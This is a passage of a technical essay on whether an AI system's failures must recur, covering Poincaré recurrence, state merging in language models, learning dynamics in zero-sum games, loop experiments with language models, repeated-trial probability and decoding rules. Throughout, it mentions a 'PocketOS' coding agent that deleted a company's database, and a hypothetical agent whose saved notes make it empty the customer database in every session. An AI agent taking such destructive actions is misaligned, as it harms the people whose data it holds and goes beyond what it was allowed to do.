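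*Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* describes a model with a finite number of states in which recurrence does not repeat history. The law governing how states change varied over cosmic history and became fixed only later. Some earlier states may recur under the fixed law, but different states will follow them. In such a model, an exact repeat of the state before an AI failure might not lead to another failure.

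Even if all the conditions held, we could learn very little about the AI system from the theorem. It would apply to the set of world states in which the PocketOS agent is deleting the database, provided that set had positive measure. It would apply in the same way to the sets in which the agent is doing harmless work or the company does not exist yet. A broken vase would also be whole again at some point. A reckless agent and a very careful one that had each failed once would have the same guarantee of failing again.

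The company, its servers and the Sun would also be long gone before any return, so the failure would recur only after matter had happened to form them all again, not during the deployment that the original question was about. Retraining the agent or switching it off would not prevent this, because the world as it was before the change would return too.

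## Whether AI systems are conservative

Premise 2 of the argument from recurrence is that the map preserves the measure. A language model that continues its own text without outside input satisfies premise 1 but can fail premise 2. Writers often call the systems that Poincaré's theorem covers "conservative", a word with two easily confused meanings.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

In physics, a conservative system loses no energy to friction. Each possible state of the ball on a spring can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with position on one axis and momentum on the other. A patch on the sheet represents a range of starting states. As the ball bobs, the patch moves and may change shape, but without friction its area stays the same. This is an example of Liouville's theorem, by which the volume of a region of states stays constant for any number of frictionless bodies. With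 friction, every point in the patch spirals in towards the state of rest, and the area shrinks towards zero.

In ergodic theory, a system is conservative if it has no wandering set of positive measure. A frictionless system may not be conservative in this sense. For example, a single particle drifting through infinite empty space obeys Liouville's theorem but never comes back.

The opposite mismatch matters more for computers. A chip running version A of the toy system gives off heat, so it isn't conservative in the physicist's sense, but the program's ten states still recur forever. Whether software will fail again therefore doesn't depend on whether its server wastes energy. From here on, "conservative" has its ergodic-theory meaning.

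A map can also be conservative without preserving the chosen measure. If state 7 in version A had weight 2 and the other nine states had weight 1, the map wouldn't preserve these weights, but every state would still return.

### How a system leaves states behind

The map that takes each number x between 0 and 1 to x/2 violates premise 2. A system that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on toward 0. Let the failure set be all the numbers above 0.5. Its length is 0.5, but its preimage is empty because the map takes no state into it. The system starts in the failure set, leaves at the first step and never fails again, even though the state space has finite length and the failure set has positive length.

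Something similar happens inside looped language models, which pass their internal numbers for a token through the same block of layers several times. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites an analysis by Blayney and colleagues in which, for the vast majority of tokens, these numbers eventually converge to a fixed point, a state that another pass through the block leaves unchanged. This happens while the model is processing a single token, so it doesn't determine whether the text as a whole settles down.

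Version D of the toy system is a finite example. It is the same as version A except that state 6 moves to 0 instead of 7. A system that starts at the failure, state 7, moves to 8, 9 and 0, and then repeats states 0 to 6 forever. State 0 now has two predecessors, 6 and 9, and state 7 has none, so the system can never return to the failure recorded in its log.

If two states of a finite system lead to the same next state, some state must have no predecessor, and the system can never return to it. States merge this way constantly in a language model. Two full context windows that differ only in their oldest token become identical if the model adds the same token to both, because the oldest token drops out at that step.

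To preserve the count, the model would have to avoid every such merger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this means that for any given text in between, each of the 50,000 possible oldest tokens would have to lead to a different new token. No useful language model works like that. If the window ends with "Once upon a", the model will usually add "time" regardless of which word came 2,000 tokens earlier. Including the random number generator in the state doesn't help, because two windows can still merge when the generator is in the same state for both.

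So premise 2 is false for a language model if the measure is the number of states. In principle, the loss of states can be very large. If each of a million states leads to a state picked at random, only about 1,250 of them lie on cycles on average, and the system can visit each of the others at most once. This shows how unusual it is for all of a system's states to recur, though, as with the random arrangements of rings, it is not an estimate for any real agent.

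### Choosing a different measure

A defender of the argument can reply that the count was the wrong measure. Premise 2 requires only some finite measure that the map preserves, and one nearly always exists. Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities that stays the same after another random step. Nikolay Krylov and Nikolay Bogolyubov proved in 1937 that every continuous map on a compact space, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, preserves at least one measure with a total of 1.

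The continuity condition is necessary. If the halving map sent 0 to 1 instead of to 0, it would be discontinuous at 0 and would preserve no measure with a total of 1.

One way to construct a preserved measure is to follow an orbit and record the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. In version D, this gives a measure of 1/7 to each state from 0 to 6 and zero to states 7, 8 and 9. The map preserves this measure. For example, the preimage of {0} is {6, 9}, which has measure 1/7 + 0 = 1/7, the same as {0}.

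Premise 2 is now true, but premise 3 is false, because the failure at state 7 has measure zero. The same thing happens with the original halving map. The only probability measure it preserves puts all its weight on 0, so the set of numbers above 0.5 has measure zero.

The argument now depends on premise 3, that the failure set has positive measure under a measure that the map preserves. On a finite state space, this comes close to assuming the conclusion. By Poincaré's theorem, any state with positive weight under a preserved measure lies on a cycle. Conversely, if a state lies on a cycle of n states, the map preserves the measure that gives each of those states weight 1/n and every other state weight zero. A state therefore has positive weight under some preserved measure exactly when the system returns to it.

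To apply the theorem to the PocketOS agent, someone would have to show that the state in which it deleted the database has positive weight, which would already show that the state lies on a cycle.

The match is less exact with infinitely many states. In the earlier example, the failures at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stop, but they take up zero per cent of the time in the long run, so a measure built from shares of time could give them zero weight.

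Language models with random sampling are a less artificial example. Zekri and colleagues show that the stationary distribution of such a model gives zero probability to every transient state, meaning a state that, with probability one, the process visits only finitely often. The six states in the 14-state example whose window is not yet full are transient, so a failure that requires a nearly empty window has measure zero. States with a full window have positive probability, but only because their model gives every token some chance of being chosen at every step. That is a reason from probability theory, independent of Poincaré's theorem, to expect a return.

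*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) considers a model in which the marker that ends a text is an absorbing state, meaning one that is never left once entered. If the model is certain to finish its text, the stationary distribution assigns a probability of 1 to that final state and 0 to everything the model wrote before it, including any catastrophic output.

### Learning systems that do return

Mathematicians have proved Poincaré recurrence for some learning systems. The main example is a pair of players that keep adjusting their strategies in a fixed zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

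In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Let x be the probability that player 1 shows heads and y the probability that player 2 does. The state of the system is the pair (x, y).

This game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. At this equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, so x = y = ½. The equilibrium is interior, meaning every action has a probability above zero.

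Suppose that both players learn by the replicator dynamics, a rule from the study of evolution. Each action's probability grows at a rate equal to the probability itself times the action's advantage over the player's average result. If player 1 shows heads, the expected result is y − (1 − y), or 2y − 1 points. Tails gives the opposite, 1 − 2y. For player 2, heads gives 1 − 2x and tails gives 2x − 1. The rule then becomes

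dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = 2y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

Player 1 moves towards heads whenever player 2 shows heads more than half the time, and player 2 moves away from whichever side player 1 favours.

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes, because the relative growth rates of its two halves, x(1 − x) and y(1 − y), add up to zero. A relative growth rate is a quantity's rate of change divided by its current value. For x(1 − x), it is (1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) times dx/dt, which simplifies to 2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1). For y(1 − y), it is 2(1 − 2y)(1 − 2x). The two rates cancel because 1 − 2y is the negative of 2y − 1.

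If play starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the product is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. Player 2 begins to favour tails, then player 1 follows, then player 2 switches to heads, and so on. The state moves around a closed loop on which the product stays at 0.04. Neither probability goes below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the players return to exactly where they started. If the failure set were a small region around the starting point, they would fail once on every lap.

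Learning in larger games need not follow closed loops, so the proof of recurrence for them uses Poincaré's theorem. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves recurrence for almost every starting point in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, for a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Under these rules, each player keeps a running score for every action and chooses the probabilities that maximize the expected score minus a penalty for relying on only a few actions. One choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamics. The result holds even if the two players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players.

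The proof must establish both conditions of Poincaré's theorem. Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe the state by the differences between each player's scores. In matching pennies, each player's difference is their score for heads minus their score for tails, so the state is two numbers. Each difference changes at a rate that depends only on the other player's strategy. A patch of states can therefore change shape, like a pack of cards pushed sideways, but its area stays the same, so the map is measure-preserving.

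But the score differences could in principle grow without limit, so the space of states has infinite area. The second part of the proof shows that each orbit still stays within a bounded region, because a quantity like the product in matching pennies stays constant along it.

*Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) compares matching pennies, played by gradient learning, with a frictionless mass on a spring. One player's strategy corresponds to the position of the mass and the other player's to its momentum. The distance from equilibrium stays constant, as the energy of the mass does, so these learners are also conservative in the physicist's sense.

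The interior equilibrium is essential. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that without it, the probabilities of some actions shrink towards zero. If the only equilibrium has each player always making the same move, play converges to it, and a mistake that players made only while trying out bad moves would then stop. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves recurrence for a class of zero-sum games whose payoffs change periodically, but shows that it can fail in other changing games.

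Recurrence is also incompatible with steady improvement. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) proves that if a learning process is Poincaré recurrent, no continuous measure of its state can keep rising or keep falling. For example, a learner whose error fell from 10 per cent to 5 per cent and never rose again could not return close to a state with 10 per cent error. Ordinary training aims for lasting improvement of this kind, so we shouldn't expect it to be recurrent. But two opponents can keep returning to earlier strategies, because each one's improvement makes the other's strategy worse.

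The theorem covers a narrow class of systems. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends recurrence to some games with more complicated payoffs, again for learning in continuous time. The PocketOS agent's weights were fixed, so it was not learning a strategy for a zero-sum game.

### Learning in steps

The replicator dynamics describe continuous change, but a computer learns in discrete steps. The multiplicative weights rule is the discrete version of the replicator dynamics. At each step, it multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor that depends on how well the action did, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

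The players start again at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, with a step size of 0.25. Player 2 expects −0.6 points from heads and 0.6 from tails, so after one step y is 1/(1 + e^0.3), or about 0.426. Player 1's two actions do equally well against y = 0.5, so x stays at 0.8. The product falls from 0.04 to about 0.0391. The new state is slightly outside the old loop, as a short step along a tangent to a circle ends slightly outside the circle.

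These errors add up instead of cancelling. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that the rule moves play away from an interior equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some action has zero probability. This happens even with some step sizes that decrease over time. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved a similar result for fixed step sizes of up to a quarter. Unless play starts at an equilibrium, it enters any region clear of the boundary only finitely often, and smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it.

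In matching pennies, the system would therefore keep returning forever to a failure set around x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 under continuous learning, but would return only finitely many times on a computer that used this rule. An approximation that is accurate over a short time can still give the wrong answer on whether the failure keeps happening.

The players may still never settle down. Cheung also shows that, in two-player games with a single, interior equilibrium and small enough steps, the probabilities of at least two actions keep falling almost to zero and then recovering. A failure defined as one of these actions having a probability above some low level would recur forever, even as the players kept drifting towards the boundary.

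The order of the updates matters too. In a simpler system with two numbers, p and q, each step adds 0.1q to p and subtracts 0.1p from q. If both updates use the old values, every patch of states grows in area by 1 per cent per step, and the system spirals outwards. If p is updated first and the new p is used to update q, each update is a shear and the area stays the same. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) uses alternating updates to preserve volume in zero-sum games, and proves recurrence for learning in discrete steps.

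Random choices can also end recurrence. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021), the players learn from randomly drawn moves instead of average results. If the game has an interior equilibrium, the share of time they spend in any region away from the boundary tends to zero, and the expected time to return to such a region is infinite.

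Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, found the same kind of drift in continuous time with random noise. They studied harmonic games, the widest class of games in which anyone has proved that this type of learning is recurrent without noise. With noise, play leaves any region away from the boundary in finite time on average, but the average time to return is infinite. They note that an individual run may still return in finite time, because rare, extremely long waits can make the average infinite.

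### Language models in a loop

The evidence for language models comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a text, feed its answer back in as the next input, and repeat. This resembles the closed system that the theorem requires, except that the models usually pick tokens at random.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. They used 1,000 English sentences and 400 Chinese ones, with models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. In each round, they generated ten candidates and kept the one with the highest probability under the model.

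The paraphrases tended to alternate between two forms. One example starts with a sentence about the filibuster, which keeps 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, the filibuster is a safeguard against a majority "dominating the minority". The eighth paraphrase uses different wording, and the ninth is the same as the seventh except for one added word. None of these three includes the original phrase about steamrolling.

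Wang and colleagues scored the pattern by comparing each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier. A score of 1 would mean that the two were always identical. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. These are strong similarities but not exact returns. At 0.83, paraphrases two rounds apart still differed by 17 per cent on average, measured in single-character edits relative to length.

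The researchers also measured how easily a model could reconstruct each text from the next one. Reconstruction was hard at first but became much easier in later rounds. The loop therefore behaves a little like version C of the toy system, which passes through its early states once and then goes round a smaller ring.

The two-step pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between prompts or models, and when they made the output more random. Replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When they told the model to avoid its previous wording as well as its current wording, it went into a three-step cycle instead.

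The instruction can matter more than the model. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-step loops with the same model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, and the same opening sentence about music. In one loop, the model had to make the sentence sound more natural without changing its meaning. In the other, it had to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea.

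Tacheny compared the outputs using their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In the rewriting loop, consecutive sentences had similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.95, and the loop appeared to settle into one group of similar sentences from step 21 on. In the negating loop, most scores were between 0.2 and 0.6, and no stable group formed. Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory.

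The exploratory loop was not necessarily wandering in the mathematical sense. With a limited text length and a fixed random number generator, it would have finitely many states and would eventually repeat one, but fifty steps were too few to show this. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a return only if the text is exactly the same, and also finds two kinds of behaviour. Some loops soon reach a fixed text or a short cycle, while others keep producing new text until the experiment ends.

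The amount of earlier text a loop keeps also affects how its outputs develop. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran 30-step loops, mainly with GPT-4o-mini, and inserted foreign text partway through. In the main experiments, the loop appended each output to a transcript. One version kept only the last 12,000 characters of the transcript, while the other kept all of it.

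In about 36 per cent of runs with limited memory, inserting 400 tokens moved the loop out of its original cluster of similar texts, and it was still outside at the end. With full memory, this happened in about half of runs at 400 tokens and in 75 to 80 per cent at 1,500 tokens. The loop with limited memory lost the inserted text within 10 to 15 steps. The same model can therefore lose or retain a disturbance, depending on the software around it.

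Kaplanski also ran pairs of loops from the same prompt without inserting anything. About 35 per cent of the pairs ended in different clusters, purely because of random sampling. The loops may have had several places to settle, or many may not have settled after 30 steps. Either way, one run that avoids a bad cluster is weak evidence that the next run will avoid it.

All of these runs are very short compared with an indefinite deployment. If a loop had a one in a thousand chance at each step of leaving the cluster where it seems to have settled, about 95 per cent of 50-step runs would end before the loop left. In Kaplanski's own data, one apparent effect of large insertions shrank by 73 per cent when the loops ran for 80 steps instead of 30.

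Similar text can also describe different states. "Delete the test database" and "delete the customer database" would probably have similar embeddings, but only the second describes a disaster. A cluster could contain both, so a system could return to the cluster without returning to the failure set. Tacheny makes a more general version of this point and does not claim that the space of embeddings is the true state space.

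These studies used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Wang and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. None of the loops had a customer database that it could delete. The experiments make it plausible that language models leave many states behind, as the argument about merging windows also implies, but they don't show whether a dangerous state would be among them.

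### Settling into failure

An AI system that contracts towards a smaller set of states may still end up failing at every step. Under the halving map, for example, a system that starts at 0.8 fails at the start and never again if the failure set is all the numbers above 0.5. If the failure set is all the numbers below 0.01, the same system works for six steps, then fails at the seventh and every step after that. The map and the starting state are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the amount of contraction which case we are in.

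A coding agent could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose it wrongly writes in its saved notes that it must empty the customer database before each backup, and it reads and copies these notes at the start of every session. Its behaviour might be very stable, and it would delete the data every time. Kaplanski makes a related point about false statements, which can also be stable once a model has settled on them. Limited memory doesn't reliably solve this, because while it can help remove a harmful instruction from a loop, Kaplanski notes that it also makes a loop harder to correct once it has drifted.

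Developers who want to rely on contraction would therefore have to know which states the agent settles into and check that none is a failure. They would also have to check the states it passes through on the way, because a catastrophe could happen before the agent settles, even if it never recurs.

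## Random sampling and failure with probability one

A system that has settled into harmless states is safe only as long as nothing moves it out of them. In version D of the toy system, state 6 moves to 0 instead of 7, so a system that has failed once never fails again. Version E adds a one in a million chance, at each step, that the system jumps to a state picked at random from all ten instead of following the map. One jump in ten lands on state 7, so the probability of failure is one in ten million at every step, wherever the system is. If it runs forever, it will fail infinitely often with probability one.

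Version E fails with probability one because it has the same small chance of failing at every step and runs forever. This result resembles Poincaré's theorem, but it doesn't depend on a preserved measure, and it applies even to a system that has never failed.

### Repeated trials

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, such as a step, a query or a conversation. Suppose the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities in the others. One trial goes well with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure in n trials is therefore

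1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is above zero, (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the probability of at least one failure approaches one. The same reasoning applies after each failure, so with probability one another failure always follows.

If p is one in a million, the probability of at least one failure in a million trials is about 63 per cent, even though the expected number of failures is one. About 37 per cent of such series contain no failures, another 37 per cent contain exactly one, and 26 per cent contain two or more, which brings the average up to one. The probability of at least one failure reaches 95 per cent after about three million trials and 99 per cent after about 4.6 million.

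### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

The formula applies only when p is the same in every trial. The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas cover probabilities that vary. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be the probabilities of failure in successive trials.

- **First lemma:** if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, then with probability one there are only finitely many failures.
- **Second lemma:** if the sum is infinite and the trials are independent, then with probability one there are infinitely many failures.

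The first lemma has a short proof that doesn't assume independence. If there are infinitely many failures, then at least one comes after trial N, however large N is. The probability of at least one failure after trial N is at most the sum of pₙ over all n > N, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Since the whole sum is finite, this remainder tends to zero as N grows. The probability of infinitely many failures is at most this remainder for every N, so it is zero.

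For example, suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in its first year, and this chance halves every year. The yearly chances add up to one in 5,000, so the system's chance of ever failing is no higher than that, even though it could fail in any year.

The proof of the second lemma uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ. The probability of no failure after trial N is the product of 1 − p over all later trials, where p is each trial's probability of failure. This product is at most e raised to minus the sum of those probabilities. The sum is infinite, so the probability of no failure after trial N is zero.

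In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give two examples that show how much the sum matters, with the end of a text as the event. In the first, the probability that the text ends at the next token starts at 50 per cent and keeps falling, to about 27, 12 and then 5 per cent. It is always positive, but it falls so fast that the text has only a 70 per cent chance of ever ending. In the second, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also approach zero, but their sum is infinite. The probability that the text is still going after n tokens is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(n + 1), so the text ends with probability one.

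The second lemma's conclusion may not hold if the trials depend on one another. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of having a flaw that makes it fail on every query, and without the flaw it never fails. Each query then has a one in a thousand chance of failure, and the sum of these probabilities over endless queries is infinite. But the probability that the model ever fails is only one in a thousand, because it either fails on the first query or never fails.

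The argument doesn't need full independence, however. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, considers a model that makes a series of claims, and assumes only that after any faultless record, the next claim has at least some fixed probability α of being wrong. Each claim then multiplies the probability of a faultless record by at most 1 − α, so after M claims that probability is at most (1 − α)ᴹ. A more general lemma in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) lets the probability of an event, given that it hasn't happened yet, vary from step to step, as long as these probabilities add up to infinity. The model with the possible flaw meets neither condition, because its probability of failure is zero after one clean query.

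Pakniyat stresses that the minimum probability α is an assumption about a particular model, set of prompts and way of choosing tokens. It doesn't follow from the architecture.

Poincaré's theorem also applies to repeated random trials if the state includes the list of all future draws. If the draws are independent and their probabilities never change, the resulting map preserves the probability measure and is ergodic, so a failure that depends on the next draw recurs by the theorem. But recurrence already follows from independence and a positive p, without the theorem.

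### Every text that fits the window

A language model that picks its tokens at random seems to be a clear case of a system with a positive chance of failure. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, z, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each token's eᶻ by the sum of eᶻ over the whole vocabulary. Since eᶻ is positive for any score, every token has a positive probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that this holds at any temperature above zero, because the temperature only divides the scores before the softmax step.

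Zekri and colleagues use this fact to prove that a model generating tokens forever has a single recurrent class. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters, and within which it can get from any state to any other. In this case, the class is the set of all full windows. If the window holds K tokens, K new tokens replace everything in it. Any K tokens can come next, so the model can get from any full window to any other in exactly K steps.

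Let ε be the smallest probability of any of these K-step moves, and take a full window that contains some catastrophic text. Whatever the window contains now, the probability that it will contain that text K tokens later is at least ε. After m blocks of K tokens, the probability that the text has not appeared is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which tends to zero. The same bound applies after each appearance, so every text that fits in the window recurs infinitely often with probability one. This is a version of the infinite monkey theorem, in which a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random forever almost surely types *Hamlet*.

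The result applies to instructions for building a weapon, but also to a refutation of those instructions and to harmless text such as cake recipes. Like recurrence of the whole universe, it holds for careful and reckless models alike.

Zekri and colleagues also give a bound on how quickly a model forgets its starting text. Let Qⁿ(i, j) be the probability that the model is in state j after n tokens if it starts in state i, and let π(j) be the probability of state j in the stationary distribution. For any n of at least K,

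|Qⁿ(i, j) − π(j)| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down to a whole number. They plot the bound with ε set to one in a million. For a real model, ε is much smaller. GPT-3 has around 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible full windows, and the probabilities of reaching them in K steps add up to one, so the smallest can't be more than about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸. The bound then stays very close to one for any number of tokens that a computer could produce, and a bound of one on a difference between two probabilities says nothing.

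Temperature greatly affects how quickly a model reaches its stationary distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with the 14 states described earlier on a sequence of 40 binary digits. It reached its stationary distribution in 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and in 30 steps at a temperature of 2, but had not reached it after a million steps at 0.2. Lower temperatures make unlikely tokens much less likely. A token that is a thousand times less probable than the favourite at temperature 1 is 10¹⁵ times less probable at 0.2, but only about 32 times less probable at 2. Every probability is still positive at 0.2, so the infinitely many returns still follow.

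### Decoding rules that set probabilities to zero

That conclusion depends on the software sampling from the model's full probability distribution, and much deployed software does not. Software uses a decoding rule to choose each token from the model's probabilities, and the most common rules give some tokens a probability of exactly zero.

Under greedy decoding, the temperature-zero rule described earlier, the text ends up in a cycle. In one experiment in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Qwen2.5 7B repeatedly rephrased a sentence this way and ended up alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". After that, the probability of it producing any other sentence was zero.

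Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens and removes the rest. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The first three add up to 0.95, so top-p sampling keeps them and scales their probabilities up to about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The fourth token's probability becomes zero. According to Aboulalaâ, top-p sampling is the default in the conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

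Aboulalaâ uses the formula for repeated trials to explain why developers cut off unlikely tokens. If the implausible tokens have a total probability of 3 per cent at each step, the probability of drawing at least one in a text of 500 tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵⁰⁰, which is above 99.9999 per cent. A single implausible token can derail the rest of the text, because the model continues from it.

Excluding the least probable tokens from sampling can turn an event with probability one into an event with probability zero. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) construct a model whose text ends with probability one if the software samples from every token. The token that ends the text is always the least probable, so a rule that excludes even one token at each step always excludes it, and the text never ends. Such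 a rule could also prevent a catastrophe that requires a very unlikely token. In version E of the toy system, a rule that kept only the most probable next state would remove the random jumps and bring back version D, in which the failure never recurs.

However, each token in a harmful text may be quite likely given the ones before it. The PocketOS agent produced the command that deleted the database, so, barring a hardware fault, that command must have had a positive probability under the decoding rule in use. The agent could produce the same command again if it got into the same context.

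Once some probabilities are zero, the proof that there is only one recurrent class no longer works, so the context that led to the failure may be a transient state, to which the system might never return. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* similarly warns that repeated rewriting is not guaranteed to have a single recurrent class.

Computers also round very small probabilities to zero. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token's probability becomes zero if its score is more than about 104 below the highest score. At a temperature of 0.2, a gap of 21 is enough, because dividing the scores by 0.2 makes every gap five times as wide.

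The random draw has limited precision too. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. A computer's dart can land on only a finite number of points. If there are 2³² evenly spaced points, a token with a probability below about one in four billion may have a piece that lies between two of them, so it can never be drawn.

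But an output with probability zero in the software may still occur on the physical machine. *Too good to be true* (2016) considers hardware faults in a cryptographic test that should almost never accept a bad parameter. A fault rate of 10⁻¹³ per month makes the test more than 2⁸⁰ times as likely to accept a maliciously chosen one. A fault on a server could likewise produce a token that the decoding rule had excluded. If such faults kept happening at or above some positive rate, and each had at least some fixed positive chance of causing the catastrophe, it would again happen infinitely often with probability one, almost regardless of the model's own probabilities.

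### Endings and fresh starts

Zekri and colleagues analyse a model that generates text forever, but real texts are finite. In *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models*, Bradley and Vigneaux (2025) describe how a text ends when the model generates the end-of-text token or the text reaches a maximum length. Du and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, generate texts that end with probability one.

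Whether a single text contains a failure therefore depends on whether the failure or the ending comes first. Suppose that at each token there is a one in 500 chance that the text ends and a one in a billion chance that the model fails. The probability that the failure comes first is about one in two million, so the text will almost certainly end without a catastrophe, even though one was possible at every token.

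Each conversation is a new trial with a failure probability of one in two million. If the conversations are independent and continue forever, the model will fail infinitely many times with probability one. Even a failure that requires a nearly empty context window can happen again, because every conversation starts with one.

For chat products, this is the strongest version of the argument, because clearing the context window removes most of what could link one conversation to the next, which makes independence a fairly realistic assumption. The argument also works if only some prompts are dangerous, as long as the supply of them is endless. If one conversation in a thousand starts with a prompt that has at least a one in a million chance of causing the failure, the probability is at least one in a billion per conversation. Independence is less plausible for an agent that saves notes between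 sessions, since a note can make a mistake more or less likely in every later session.

### Claims that failure is inevitable

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues apply the argument from repeated trials to ruin, meaning harm from which there is no recovery. They write that if you survive a tiny risk of ruin and keep taking it, you will "eventually go bust with probability 1". Their example is a risk of one in ten thousand per exposure, which makes the probability of ruin 63 per cent after 10,000 exposures and more than 99 per cent after 50,000. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

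They make an exception for risks that are "practically of probability zero". They point out that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations every day for 3 billion years. That is about 10²⁴ variations, so the risk from each is presumably tiny, although this evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. But the mathematics applies to tiny risks too. If each variation had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of causing ruin, the probability of ruin would be about one in a million over the next 3 billion years and still one over infinite time.

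The exception therefore makes sense only over a limited period. Over such a period, an AI system with a low enough probability of failure could qualify for it too.

Yampolskiy claims more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that "every security system will eventually fail." He argues that AI safety has to stop every attack, because a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery, but he also argues that this standard is unachievable.

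A system that is not completely secure might still never fail. Its probability of failure at each step might shrink fast enough for the sum of those probabilities to be finite, or it might have a flaw that nobody ever finds.

Security research also supports the claim that no system is completely secure. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) argues that we must assume any sufficiently large software system has security flaws. One reason is that nobody can list every property a system needs to be secure. For example, a cryptographic program can compute every answer correctly and still leak its key if its running time depends on the key. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) adds that we can prove a system insecure but never conclusively prove it secure, because a future attack may fall outside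 the model we tested.

These are good reasons not to assume that p is zero. But "eventually" requires either that p has a minimum value above zero or that the probabilities add up to infinity, and these reasons don't establish either. Attackers make a minimum more plausible than random inputs would, since they search for flaws deliberately and remember what they learn, but defenders can repair the flaws that attackers reveal.

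### Chance and ignorance

So far, p has been a chance that depends on the system and its inputs. Uncertainty about the value of p is different, and more trials don't turn that uncertainty into a certainty of failure.

Suppose an engineer has a 30 per cent credence, or degree of belief, that a certain failure is impossible, and a 70 per cent credence that it has a probability p of one in a million per run. The engineer's overall probability of at least one failure in n runs is 0.7 × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). This is about 44 per cent for a million runs, and it approaches but never exceeds 70 per cent as n grows.

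Version B of the toy system, with its two separate rings, has the same structure. Someone who thinks the system is equally likely to be on either ring should give failure a probability of 50 per cent, even if the system runs forever.

Clean runs should raise the engineer's credence that failure is impossible. A million clean runs are certain if failure is impossible, but have a probability of only 37 per cent if p is one in a million. The credence should therefore rise from 30 to about 54 per cent after a million clean runs, and to above 99.9 per cent after ten million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) also takes into account the possibility that software has no faults, and calculates the most pessimistic predictions that fit an assessor's beliefs. The predicted probability of getting through a series of future runs without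 failure falls as the series gets longer, but only as far as the lowest credence that the software has no faults that still fits the evidence.

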